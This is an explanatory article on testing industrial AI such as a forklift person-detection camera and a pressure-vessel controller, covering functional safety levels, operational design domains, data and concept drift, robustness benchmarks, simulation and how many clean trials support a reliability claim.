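# Testing industrial AI for new operating environments and adversarial attacks, and planning its fallbacks

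## Industrial AI and the basic ideas of functional safety

Industrial AI is the use of artificial intelligence, mostly machine learning, in places that make, move or supply things, such as factories, refineries, warehouses, power grids and waterworks. Much of it runs on or beside operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. A wrong output can overfill a tank or leave a truck rolling towards someone, so developers and buyers want to know beforehand whether a system will work reliably. This is hard to predict because conditions on site may differ from those in the training data, and because someone may deliberately try to make the system fail. Engineers who test for these problems and plan what takes over when the system fails borrow most of their vocabulary from functional safety. This branch of engineering deals with electrical, electronic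 and programmable devices that act when something dangerous happens.

### What AI does in plants, warehouses and utilities

Much industrial AI is used for prediction. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government bodies, groups established and potential uses by how close they are to the machinery. Sensors and actuators at the lowest level supply the data. Just above them, some programmable logic controllers (the rugged computers that control a machine or production line) run small pre-trained models that flag anomalies, balance loads or help keep a process in a known safe condition. Supervisory systems monitor a whole process for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operators. At the site level, some models use months of stored readings to estimate when a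 pump or motor will need repair (predictive maintenance), and others recommend actions to control-room staff. Large language models are mostly used further from the machinery, in business offices, typically with data that staff have exported from the plant.

Industrial AI is also commonly used for visual inspection, in which a trained classifier sorts camera images of parts into sound and defective. If it makes a mistake, the factory ships a defective part or scraps a sound one. This costs money, but the classifier doesn't control any machinery that could crush someone.

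Engineers have usually tailored a robot's control program to one machine, one task and one setting. Robotic foundation models could remove much of that labour, because they are large models trained on varied data to adapt to new tasks or robot arms with little extra engineering. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) scored 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. A language model helped with the 48,276 judgements. The researchers validated its judgements against those of experts and had it judge conservatively, so the scores may be somewhat harsh. A typical model did well on a few requirements and poorly on the rest. This unevenness matters more than the total scores, because a factory needs safety, speed, robust perception and affordable integration in the same machine.

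### A vessel and a forklift

In a chemical plant, a learned controller might set the feed to a pressure vessel, using readings of temperature, flow and pressure to adjust the inlet and get the most product out of the vessel. The vessel also has a high-pressure trip, which uses no machine learning and has its own pressure transmitter, logic and shutdown valve. Mary Ann Lundteigen, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes how such a trip works in her course text *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026). The transmitter sends the pressure to the logic, which compares it with a fixed threshold. If the pressure is above the threshold, the logic switches off a signal to a solenoid, and the shutdown valve closes. A compressed spring can close the valve, so that it also shuts if the power fails, a property engineers call fail-safe.

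One example is a warehouse forklift with a forward-facing camera. A neural network detects people in the camera's images and triggers the brake when it detects one in the truck's path. No other device on the truck brakes for a person the network misses.

Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers both arrangements. The vessel's AI system controls the equipment but is outside the conventional safety function that guards it. The forklift's AI performs nearly all of the safety function. A bad decision by the vessel's controller can therefore burst the vessel only if the trip also fails, whereas the forklift's safety function fails whenever the network misses a person.

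### Hazard, risk, safety function and demand

The definitions come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, first published in 1998 and now in its 2010 edition. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as gas under pressure or a moving two-tonne truck. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. A safe state is one in which the risk of harm is tolerable.

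For the vessel, the safe state is roughly "off", with the feed shut and the pressure falling. Other systems must keep running to stay safe. Lundteigen lists chemical processes that must continue until a reaction has finished, because stopping midway could cause a runaway, and nuclear plants that must keep their cooling water moving. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. Getting to the safe state can also be dangerous. For example, an airbag that inflates on an open road may make the driver lose control of the car.

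A demand is an event that requires a safety function to act. On the vessel, a demand occurs whenever the pressure rises to the trip's threshold. On the forklift, it occurs whenever someone stands in the way. *Control systems*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the boundary between low-demand and high-demand mode at one demand a year. A function that must act no more often than that works in low-demand mode, and engineers rate it by its probability of failing when called on. Above that rate, it works in high-demand mode, and they rate it by dangerous failures per hour. They also use the hourly measure for functions in continuous mode, which keep equipment safe as part of normal running, as railway signalling does. The trip is a low-demand function if the controller regulates the pressure well. The forklift camera is clearly a high-demand function,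 and Lundteigen gives emergency brakes as another example.

### Two ways to fail

Safety engineers divide failures by cause. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time, as when a transmitter's electronics burn out. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake in specification, design, installation or operation, and only a change to one of these removes it. Lundteigen and Rausand give two examples in *Failures and Failure Classification*, a valve installed the wrong way round and a gas detector whose protective cover was left on after commissioning. Such a mistake can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition occurs, and it then causes the same failure each time that condition returns. So a system that has shown no systematic failures in one set of conditions may still have them in another.

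Random failures can be estimated statistically because components of a given type wear out at a measurable rate. A spare helps against them, since two transmitters seldom burn out in the same week. It helps much less against a systematic fault, because two identical units contain the same mistake and the same condition makes both fail at once. This is a common cause failure, in which one event disables two protections meant to be independent. Lundteigen and Rausand add that plants often see higher failure rates than manufacturers quote. The quoted rates cover mainly random failures, but plants also experience systematic ones.

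Many systematic faults go back to the specification, the document that sets out what the system must do. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) analyses incidents in which control systems failed. *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, on the trade site FMLink, reports that of 34 such incidents, 44 per cent were caused primarily by inadequate specification and 20 per cent by changes after commissioning. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, but HSE maintained in the 2003 edition that its findings still held.

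### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 groups the reliability required of safety functions into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. A SIL applies to a single safety function and takes one of two forms, depending on how often the function is called on. The table is based on Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
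| --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | one in a billion to one in 100 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | one in 100 million to one in ten million |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | one in ten million to one in a million |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | one in a million to one in 100,000 |

Lundteigen works through an example of a tank similar to the vessel above. An outlet valve closes by mistake about once a year, and the pressure builds. The owner will accept dangerous overpressure once in 1,000 years, so the protections together must make it 1,000 times rarer. An electronic trip reduces the frequency by a factor of 100, and a mechanical relief valve reduces it by a further factor of ten. The trip may therefore fail on at most one demand in 100, a probability of 0.01. This is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter level, SIL 2. The relief valve gets no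 SIL, because functional safety standards do not cover purely mechanical devices.

The same arithmetic shows why an AI system outside the safety function can still affect safety. Suppose a learned controller takes over the tank and, on a feedstock it handles badly, drives the pressure to the threshold twice a year instead of once. The trip and the relief valve are unchanged, but overpressure now occurs every 500 years. The trip also now operates in high-demand mode, where its old rating no longer applies.

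The hourly column applies to the forklift. The level the camera needs depends on a risk assessment of the warehouse, but this example uses SIL 2. At its least strict, SIL 2 allows one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. If people cross the truck's path twenty times an hour and each missed person counts as a dangerous failure, that limit is one miss in twenty million crossings. A network that detected 99.9 per cent of people would miss someone every fifty hours on average. Most of the people missed might step aside unhurt, but the SIL limits dangerous failures of the function whether or not anyone is injured.

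The calculated probabilities leave out some kinds of failure, especially systematic ones, so each SIL also sets how much care the makers must take over hardware, software, procedures and tools. For software written from scratch, the standard strongly recommends programming languages that let a compiler catch many mistakes, and it advises against constructs that are hard to verify. These practices are meant to make design mistakes rare and easy to find, since engineers cannot calculate how likely such mistakes are.

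### Why a learned model fits badly

Lundteigen gives the sample requirement that the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure. Designers break this requirement down until it names a transmitter, the input card and channel that receive its signal, and the valve that must close. A tester can check each detail against the finished system, then raise the pressure signal past the threshold and see whether the valve closes.

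No one can list every case that "brake when a person is in the path" must cover, which is why developers train a network for the task. People crouch, carry boxes that hide their faces, wear reflective jackets and stand half behind racks. The developers collect images, label the people in them and choose a loss function, a formula that scores the network's errors during training. As the technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards explains, the training data and the loss function take the place of a specification. This leaves no separate statements of required behaviour to trace through the design or test one at a time.

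Neural networks are also harder to repair safely. In a conventional system, engineers normally design each safety measure so that it does not interfere with the others, and they verify it separately. If the forklift network misses crouching people, the developers might add pictures of them and retrain it. But retraining can change parameters throughout the network, so it may become worse at detecting people carrying boxes, and the developers would have to test it again to find out.

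A network's misses are much closer to systematic failures than to random ones, although they look haphazard and developers report them as percentages. A network with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same image, so the condition that caused a miss will cause it again. No part has worn out, and a second camera running the same network is likely to miss the same person. The percentage describes how often the triggering conditions turned up in the test, and they may turn up more often in another warehouse.

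Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions at all. She argues from the standard's expectation that safety software be correctly specified, free from built-in design faults, simple and predictable. A large network does poorly on each. According to the technical report, mature standards either leave AI out or, in some cases, forbid it. The report is an attempt to resolve this, and the standards bodies are now turning it into a formal standard.

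When programmable controllers reached industry in the 1980s, many safety engineers raised objections like those now made to AI. They said software was less transparent than wired relays, harder to verify, and liable to contain faults that stayed hidden until some unusual condition exposed them. The profession worked out how to use software safely, and IEC 61508 was a large part of the result. This is a reason for optimism about AI, but a limited one, because the methods that made software acceptable rely on people reading the program and comparing it with its specification. People can read the code that runs a neural network, but what the network has learned is stored in numerical parameters that nobody can read in that way.

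If a learned model is simple enough, such as a linear formula with a few coefficients, engineers can examine what it learned, check it against the physics and then treat it much like any other software under the existing standards. A simple controller for the vessel might qualify, but a network that recognises people in camera images will not.

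## When an operating environment counts as new

Suppose a warehouse buys the forklift camera because the network detected 99.9 per cent of people in the developer's test. How well it works in the warehouse depends on how the building and truck differ from those in the test. The aisles may be darker than the developer allowed for, or the images may look unlike anything in the training data. Both may be ordinary, but more people may crouch at low shelves. Even if the images are identical to those in the test, a faster truck may brake too late. Engineers tend to call all these differences "drift" or "distribution shift", although their remedies have little in common.

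### Writing down the operational design domain

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers say they designed it to work in. The term comes from automated driving, where a manufacturer might restrict a car to motorways in dry weather. For the forklift camera, the developer could describe the domain in a one-page document before collecting any images, and the buyer could later compare it with the building. The numbers in the forklift example are illustrative.

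| Condition | Stated limits | Check on site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighting | 100 to 1,000 lux at chest height, no low sun in the lens | Light meter in every aisle, by day and by night |
| Dust | A test card stays legible in the image at 15 metres | Card test each shift, after wiping the lens |
| Floor | Dry, level concrete | Braking test from full speed |
| Clothing | Work clothes, winter coats, hoods, vests with reflective strips | List of the garments that staff and visitors wear |
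| Speed | At most 2 metres per second | Setting of the truck's speed limiter |
| Camera mounting | 2.1 metres high, tilted 10 degrees down, within 1 degree; fixed exposure settings | Gauge after every service or knock |

Someone on site can measure or look up each of these. An entry such as "normal warehouse lighting" would be useless, because nobody could tell when the building no longer met it.

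A developer can raise a network's measured detection rate by narrowing the domain. If the camera does badly in dust, the developer can exclude dust, but the warehouse then has to stop its trucks whenever someone sweeps the floor. The domain has to include any condition the site cannot prevent, such as people crouching to pick up dropped boxes.

No such list is complete. The table, for example, has no entry for mirrors or for pallets wrapped in shiny film. The cautious rule is to treat an unlisted condition as outside the domain until someone has tested it. Otherwise, any condition the developer forgot to list would count as inside the domain.

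### Outside the domain, unlike the training data, or merely rare

A site has left the domain when its conditions fall outside the limits set in the document, as when half the lamps fail and an aisle drops to 30 lux. An input is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data, which can happen without the site leaving the domain. If a developer promised that the camera would work in cold stores but never photographed one, images from a cold store will be out-of-distribution even though they are well inside the domain. Another developer may have trained on thousands of images at 30 lux and set the limit at 100 out of caution, so an image taken at 30 lux would be outside the domain but need not be out-of-distribution.

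An unusual input need not cause a failure either. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) altered the images that OpenVLA, a robot model, received in simulation. Covering part of the view with a black rectangle cut its successes from 57 in 100 attempts to 17. When the colours were changed, it had no failures in 100 attempts. The model failed 43 times on unaltered images, so the colour result is odd and only weak evidence that the change was harmless. The general point still holds, and Mahato and Ren add that a familiar-looking input may come just before a failure.

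A rare case inside the domain does not make the environment new. For example, someone lying on the floor behind a pallet, in good light and ordinary clothes, is within all the limits in the table. But a test of 1,000 ordinary crossings would probably not include this case.

### The same distinctions in probabilities

Let *x* be an input, such as a camera image, and *y* the correct output, "brake" or "don't brake". P(x) describes how often each input turns up. P(y given x) describes how likely each output is to be the correct one once the input is known. Multiplied together they give the probability of every pairing of input and correct output:

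P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

The joint distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y is the product of P(x) and P(y given x), so if it changes, at least one of those two factors must have changed. Data drift is a change in P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift when P(y given x) stays fixed. Concept drift is a change in P(y given x).

Data drift can raise the error rate even if every image is familiar. Suppose the network misses 0.05 per cent of standing people and 1 per cent of crouching people, and 5 per cent of the people in the test were crouching. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.1 per cent, which matches the 99.9 per cent detection rate in the developer's brochure. In a warehouse with low shelves, 30 per cent of people might be crouching. The miss rate is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.34 per cent, more than three times as high, although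 the network and the correct answer for each image are the same.

An out-of-distribution input is a single *x* for which P(x) was close to zero in the training data. Getting a thousand such inputs in a week, rather than just one, suggests that P(x) has changed.

The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards uses both drift terms, but its definition of concept drift is muddled. It defines concept drift as a change in the relationship between the inputs and the model's output, but in a model with fixed parameters that relationship never changes, and only the correct output does. The definition also says that the distribution of inputs changes along with concept drift, but the inputs stay the same in the report's own example, which is the better guide. The report also counts as data drift some cases where nothing drifted and the developers had chosen unrepresentative training data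 from the start.

### A faster machine, a new sensor, winter and a dim room

In that example, a model uses a time-of-flight sensor, which measures distance by timing reflected light, to judge how close an operator may safely come to a machine. Someone then speeds up the machine, and the old distance is too short. The effect of speed can be calculated for the forklift, which needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and 3.75 metres from 3 metres per second. When the camera shows a person 3 metres ahead, a truck at the lower speed can carry on for a moment and still stop in time, but a truck at the higher speed cannot stop in time even though the image is the same.

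This is concept drift without data drift, so comparing the new images with the old ones would not reveal it. Adding new images would not help either, unless the developers also relabelled the old ones with the longer distance. The operational design domain has an entry for speed, so it can be used to catch the change, but only if whoever adjusts the speed limiter reads it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards lists a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage as data drift, since a constant offset shifts all the readings. On the vessel, this data drift can turn into concept drift. Suppose the learned controller's new pressure transmitter reads half a bar low, so that a true 8.5 bar appears as 8.0. If the controller is holding a pressure target, it raises the feed until the readings return to their usual level. P(x) then looks normal again, but the correct feed for a reading of 8.0 is now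 lower than before, which is concept drift. The vessel also runs half a bar closer to the trip's threshold. The trip has its own transmitter and still works, though it will probably face more demands. The remedy is to correct the offset, and the report suggests building some models so that they can estimate such corrections in service.

The vessel is also outside its domain if the document names the transmitter model and its calibration, but not if the document covers only temperatures, flows and pressures.

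Winter brings the forklift dark afternoons, thick coats and low sun through the loading doors. This is data drift, because a person in a coat is still a person to brake for. If the developers collected images over a whole year, winter is not new relative to the training data, though it may be new relative to a test carried out in July. For the vessel, winter may mean colder cooling water, which carries away more heat and changes the safe feed. If the water temperature is one of the model's inputs, this is data drift. If it is not, the same readings now call for a different feed, and it is concept drift. Writing *z* for whatever the model does not measure,

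P(y given x) = Σ P(y given x, z) × P(z given x), summed over the values of z.

A change in *z* alone is therefore enough to change P(y given x), so much concept drift is ordinary physical change in a variable that the model doesn't receive as an input. Adding a sensor for that variable can turn the concept drift into data drift, which is an easier problem.

Lighting can change a great deal while a network's inputs change little. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports tests of four learned controllers on a small pick-and-place robot arm. The light in the room fell by a factor of 11.5, but average image brightness fell by only 3 per cent on the front camera and 19 per cent on the wrist camera, most likely because both cameras adjusted their exposure automatically. The success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss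 of 23 points to a gain of 19, so there were too few trials to establish that the arm is robust to dim light. The brightness measurements do show why the forklift's domain should specify exposure settings as well as lux, because lux measures the light in the room and is a poor guide to the images that reach the network.

### How far performance falls

The clearest measurements from industrial inspection use MVTec AD 2, a set of more than 8,000 images published by MVTec, a German maker of machine-vision software. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) describes eight inspection tasks, with products such as cans, fabric, rice and glass vials. A model trains only on images of defect-free products and must then mark the defective pixels in new images. One hidden test set has the same lighting as the training images. A second shows the same scenes under a random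 mix of familiar and unfamiliar lighting, so a lower score on it is due to the lighting rather than harder defects.

*From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest on these images. It uses an F1 score, which is high only if a model marks most of the defective pixels and few sound ones. When the lighting varied, the score of an older method, MSFlow, fell from 21.8 to 9.0 out of 100, a loss of 59 per cent. The winning entry's score fell only from 53.8 to 51.4. Percentage losses can mislead when the starting score is low. PatchCore, another older method, lost just 8 per cent, but its score started at 3.7.

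The averages also hide large differences between products. A newer system, described in *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026), averaged 57.4 under the training lighting and 54.4 under the mixture. Under the mixture, its score rose slightly on rice but fell from 11.6 to 0.4 on cans, so a can factory would learn little from the average.

The kind of lighting matters too. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) breaks down results on the public part of the dataset by lighting condition. In telling defective images from sound ones, one version of the model lost 6.7 points under one condition and 0.2 under another. A second version lost less on this task but more on locating the defects. The individual figures are noisy because there are only 4 to 12 sound images for each product and condition. New backgrounds can also reduce performance. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based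 Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) describes a version of an older MVTec dataset that places the same products against new backgrounds. Popular methods lost 1.7 to 16 points on it.

Comparisons between benchmarks show larger drops. PatchCore scores 99.1 per cent on the older MVTec dataset and 71.0 per cent on AeBAD-S, which varies background, light and viewpoint. *SPARC* (2026) points out that such gaps also reflect different products and harder defects, not just changed conditions. Comparisons within a single benchmark still show substantial losses.

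For robots, a change in camera position usually matters more than a change in lighting. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied a set of simulated tabletop tasks in seven ways to produce 10,030 test tasks. It tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, which are one type of the robotic foundation models that Kube and colleagues assessed. *ΔWAM* (2026) adds results for newer models. The table gives the percentage of tasks the models completed under five of the seven changes.

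| Model | Unchanged | Lighting | Background | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Object layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 60.9 | 96.2 | 58.4 |

Some of these changes turn the camera by only 2 to 10 degrees, but others double its distance or move it around the scene by 15 degrees or more. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which understates the larger ones. The scores also depend on how the model was prepared, since *ΔWAM* lists a second run of π0 that reached 61.0 per cent under camera changes instead of 13.8. When Fei and colleagues applied two changes at once to OpenVLA-OFT, it did worse than the losses from each change alone predicted. A site that differs in several small ways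 may therefore be harder than tests of each difference suggest.

They also found that some models coped with poor light because a camera on the robot's wrist gave them a second, closer view. With the main camera blacked out completely, three models still completed 43 to 67 per cent of tasks, but success fell almost to zero when both cameras were blacked out. The forklift doesn't have this second view.

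A smaller experiment on a real arm showed the same pattern. According to *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), dimming the room from about 300 lux to 27 reduced successes from 49 out of 50 attempts to 46. With the camera rotated by about 13 degrees, the arm succeeded in 11 out of 50. A knock from a pallet could easily turn a forklift's camera bracket that far, which is why the domain sets a mounting tolerance of 1 degree.

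The closest evidence for the forklift comes from tests of cars. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three small SUVs at 40 kilometres an hour towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night, varying its clothing and the street lighting over 167 trials. The Subaru hit the mannequin in 2 per cent of its trials, the Honda in 84 per cent and the Mazda in 88 per cent. When the mannequin wore black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down at any level of street lighting, though both slowed in some trials when it wore plain black.

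The strips make a person easier for human drivers to recognise. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the strips broke up the human outline the systems expected. They note that roadworkers' clothing has similar strips, though on fluorescent material, which might make a difference. The study tested only three cars and used a standard mannequin rather than a person, but its results are still a strong reason to list reflective clothing in the forklift's domain and test it. AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news item on tests by the American motoring association AAA, reports similarly mixed effects. High-visibility clothing improved night-time avoidance in some cases and caused a complete loss of detection in others.

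### Whether large pretrained models have solved the problem

Some of these losses are shrinking quickly. Many newer systems start from a large model already trained on a huge and varied collection of images, so far fewer conditions are new to them. Heckler-Kram and colleagues say such models played a central part in the contest's gains, in which the best score more than doubled and the loss from changed lighting fell to 4 per cent. *Adapting a Vision Foundation Model for Fracture Characterization in Acoustic Image Logs* (2026) tested models on outlining rock fractures in borehole scans. On boreholes not used in training, the pretrained model's overlap with the experts' outlines fell from 0.655 to 0.624, while that of the best model trained from scratch fell about twice as far, from 0.611 to 0.545.

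Robots have improved as well. In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), models succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time across changes in shadow and colour and a 500-fold range of light intensity. *WLA³* (2026) reports that a real robot succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time on average across six tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds, nearly 16 percentage points above π0.5. The same AAA tests found that cars avoided 60 per cent of night-time pedestrian collisions in 2025, up from none in 2019, though the news item does not attribute this to pretraining.

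However, the claim that the problem is obsolete is greatly overstated. Changed lighting did not reduce π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Plus, but on a second benchmark in the *ΔWAM* paper, with two-armed robots, similar changes cut it from 78.4 to 49.6 per cent. A buyer who had seen only the LIBERO-Plus results could reasonably have concluded that π0.5 was robust to lighting. Camera changes on the second benchmark reduced the ΔWAM model's success rate from 92.2 to 19.1 per cent, and no model in the comparison got above 46 per cent.

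Targeted training can close much of the gap when developers know which change to expect. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a model whose success rate fell from 91 to 17 per cent when the camera moved. Training on the same moments redrawn from several viewpoints raised the rate with the moved camera to 87 per cent without hurting performance from the original viewpoint. Mixing in images from other cameras raised it to 75 per cent but made the model worse from the original viewpoint. Fei and colleagues had similar success with camera changes, but the same varied training raised success from unfamiliar starting poses only from 22 to 30 per cent. A written domain helps because developers can use it to choose which variations to train on.

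Benchmark scores may also overstate how well pretrained models perform. Heckler-Kram and colleagues warn, about another part of their contest, that nobody can verify whether the test images were already in the pretraining data. They recommend judging such models on a factory's own unpublished images. No entrant in the lighting contest reported speed or memory use, so the results don't show whether the models are fast enough for a forklift, whose computer has only a fraction of a second to process each image.

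More pretraining also does little about concept drift when the cause is missing from the inputs. A network that recognised every person in every warehouse would still brake too late if someone raised the truck's speed without changing the braking distance. The vessel's controller cannot infer from a plausible reading of 8.0 bar that the transmitter is off by half a bar. It would need a second measurement or a technician to recalibrate the transmitter.

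## What a test result says about a new site

Developers usually test a learned system first on stored data and last at the buyer's site. The early tests are cheap and can cover thousands of cases, but they leave out most of the machine. The later tests include the whole machine but allow far fewer trials. If the forklift network's 99.9 per cent figure came from stored images, it measures only the network's performance, and a truck can still hit someone its network has recognised.

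### Held-out data and graded disturbances

Held-out data are labelled examples that developers keep out of training. For the forklift they might be 10,000 images, each labelled by a person to show whether someone is in the truck's path. A test on them measures how often the network errs on images from the same collection. It also exposes overfitting, where a network does well on its training images because it has memorised their details. But the two sets must be separate. If developers split neighbouring frames of a video between them, they are partly testing the network on near-copies of its training images. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards suggests enforcing the separation with software tools or separate teams.

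The technical report also gives criteria that tie the test data to the hazard analysis, the engineers' study of what could go wrong and hurt someone. The data should include every dangerous scenario in that analysis, with the reasonable variations of each and enough examples of every variation. A set of 10,000 images with only three crouching people would not meet this standard, even if the network's average score were high. The results should also change little when an image changes in ways a person would consider unimportant.

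Even a test set that meets all these criteria omits any hazard the engineers did not think of. It also cannot reveal late braking, because the test involves no braking. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly or fails safely when conditions change.

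A stress test degrades the same held-out images by measured amounts. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure developed by the French research programme Confiance.ai. Engineers first state how strong a disturbance the model must withstand and how far its behaviour may then deviate from normal. They apply the disturbance, run the model and compare its behaviour with normal. If the deviation is far over the limit, they stop, but if it is only slightly over, they can weaken the disturbance until the model stays within the limit.

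Suppose the requirement is that the forklift network lose at most 0.2 percentage points of detection under three pixels of motion blur. In testing, it loses 0.3 points at three pixels and 0.2 at two. The network fails the requirement, although the developer now knows that it tolerates two pixels. Nobody should change the requirement to two pixels without first measuring how much the camera shakes on the truck.

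The programme's tools imitate faults such as electrical noise, vibration, poor focus and dead pixels. Its partners tried them on weld inspection and other industrial tasks but kept the results confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well artificial disturbances predict the effects of real ones. Stress tests also tend to vary one thing at a time, so they miss the extra harm that several changes can cause together.

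### Simulation, and how engineers validate a simulator

A stored image stays the same whatever the network decides. In a simulation, the system's output affects its next input, as it does in a plant. Engineers usually connect more of the real system in steps. On the vessel, they begin with the model in the loop, meaning that the trained model sets the feed to a simulated vessel, which returns new temperatures and pressures. This shows whether the controller settles or makes the pressure swing up and down. With the software in the loop, they replace the model with the program that will run in the plant, and can catch rounding errors and conversion mistakes. With the hardware in the loop, that program runs on the real control computer, wired to equipment that imitates the transmitters and the valve. Late outputs and wrongly scaled signals show up here. (Engineers abbreviate "software in the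 loop" to SIL, which has nothing to do with safety integrity levels.)

A simulated vessel can run away a thousand times overnight without hurting anyone. Engineers can break a sensor and a valve at the same moment, and they know the true state of the vessel exactly. All this is worth only as much as the simulator, and the Bureau's technical report lists four things to establish about it:

- Fitness for purpose: the simulator represents what matters to this test. If the forklift's domain excludes night work, nobody needs to validate the simulated camera in the dark.
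- Capability: the tests would reveal the faults that matter. A simulated vessel with constant cooling water cannot reveal a problem that appears in winter.
- Correctness: the simulator's code and calculations do what its designers intended.
- Accuracy: its results match measurements from the real world, first for each part and then for the parts together.

To check the simulator's accuracy, engineers could feed last year's inlet settings into the simulated vessel and compare its pressures with the plant's records. A good match would be evidence of accuracy only under the conditions in which the plant ran. The simulator is most useful for runaway reactions, which those records probably don't contain, so its accuracy there depends on the physics the engineers built into it. Running the same scenarios at every step, and a few on the real equipment, helps to locate errors.

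*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that fast, cheap computers have made extremely long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle, the source of the correct answers, can be trusted. If the people labelling the forklift's images overlook someone in one image out of 1,000, no number of images can show that the network misses only one person in twenty million.

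### Trials on site, with and without control

Trials on site include effects that simulators handle badly, such as hardware delays and one fault setting off another. At 2 metres per second, an extra fifth of a second between capturing an image and braking adds 40 centimetres to the stopping distance. Staff can push a dummy into the truck's path in every aisle and measure the gap left when the truck stops. They may also find hazards missing from the hazard analysis, such as a mirror at a junction. But a site can perhaps do a few hundred runs, which will reveal a bad mismatch between the camera and the building but probably not a rare failure to detect an obstacle.

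Running the system in parallel supplies many more cases. The system receives live inputs from the site, and its outputs go to a log while a driver or the existing controller stays in charge, so a wrong output harms nobody.

Deciding which outputs were wrong is harder. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses this problem for a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. If there is no intervention, the later record shows whether one was necessary, but a safe outcome after an intervention does not show that it was necessary, so analysts must reconstruct what would have happened without it. For the forklift, they can often decide by checking the video for a person in its path.

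Parallel running is less informative for the vessel. If the learned controller proposes a feed of 12 tonnes an hour while the existing controller sets 10, nobody observes the pressure that 12 would have produced. After an hour of following its own proposals, the learned controller might have brought the vessel to a state that the existing controller never allows, so parallel running cannot test the learned controller in that state.

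The log also has to record false alarms and misses separately. Salako and Muhammad give an example of a log of 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two misses. If it recorded only the total of four errors, it wouldn't show whether the system had missed danger four times or never. They show that an assessor working from such coarse records can make dangerously optimistic claims even when trying to be cautious.

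### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the number of clean trials that supports a claim with 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01, *n* is 298.1, so the test needs 299 clean trials. For small *p*, *n* is close to 3/*p*. If failures instead occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λT), and *T* must be about 3/λ.

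| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Clean record needed |
| --- | --- |
| Fails fewer than 1 trial in 100 | 299 trials |
| Fails fewer than 1 trial in 1,000 | 2,995 trials |
| Misses fewer than 1 person in 20 million | about 60 million crossings |
| Fails less than once per million hours | about 3 million hours, or 342 years |

The 95 per cent confidence figure means that a system that fails 1 per cent or more of trials would pass all 299 at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that a system that passed is 95 per cent likely to have a failure rate below 1 per cent, because that also depends on how likely such a rate was before the test.

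A single failure among the trials raises the number needed to support the 1 per cent claim from 299 to 473. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, likewise find that each further failure adds greatly to the testing required. After a failure, developers may retrain the network and start the test again. If they do this with 14 versions that all really fail 1 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one passes is about 51 per cent. A buyer should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested.

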